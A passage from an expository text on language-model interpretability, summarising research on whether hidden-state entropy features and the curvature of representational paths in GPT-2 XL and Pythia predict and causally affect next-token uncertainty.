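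The model apparently makes little use of this information. Pushing the hidden state towards the average for high or low entropy hardly changed the output's entropy, but a similar representation of how surprising the latest token was did affect it. A probe can therefore predict the output's entropy from features that have little or no influence on it.

King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested a geometric measure on two older models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. As a model reads a text, its hidden states at one layer trace a path from token to token:

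v(k) = h(k+1) − h(k)

Curvature is the average of the three latest angles between consecutive steps v(k). A straighter path should be easier to extend, which should make the next token easier to predict. Curvature correlated with next-token entropy, most strongly in the middle layers. But the correlation peaked at about 0.15 in cross-validation, so curvature accounts for only about 2% of the variation in entropy.

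Curvature responded to an intervention, unlike the entropy averages of G. and Lindsey. King and colleagues shifted single hidden states at layer 21 of GPT-2 XL and layer 11 of Pythia by a fifth of the distance to the next token's hidden state. Curvature and entropy changed together when the shift lay along the directions of the recent path, but not when it was random or followed the main directions of variation in the data. They also trained small GPT-2 models with a penalty on curvature in two middle layers, which slightly lowered the entropy without making the predictions worse. Curvature may thus have a small causal role in setting the entropy, but it is a far weaker estimate of entropy than a readout from the final hidden state.
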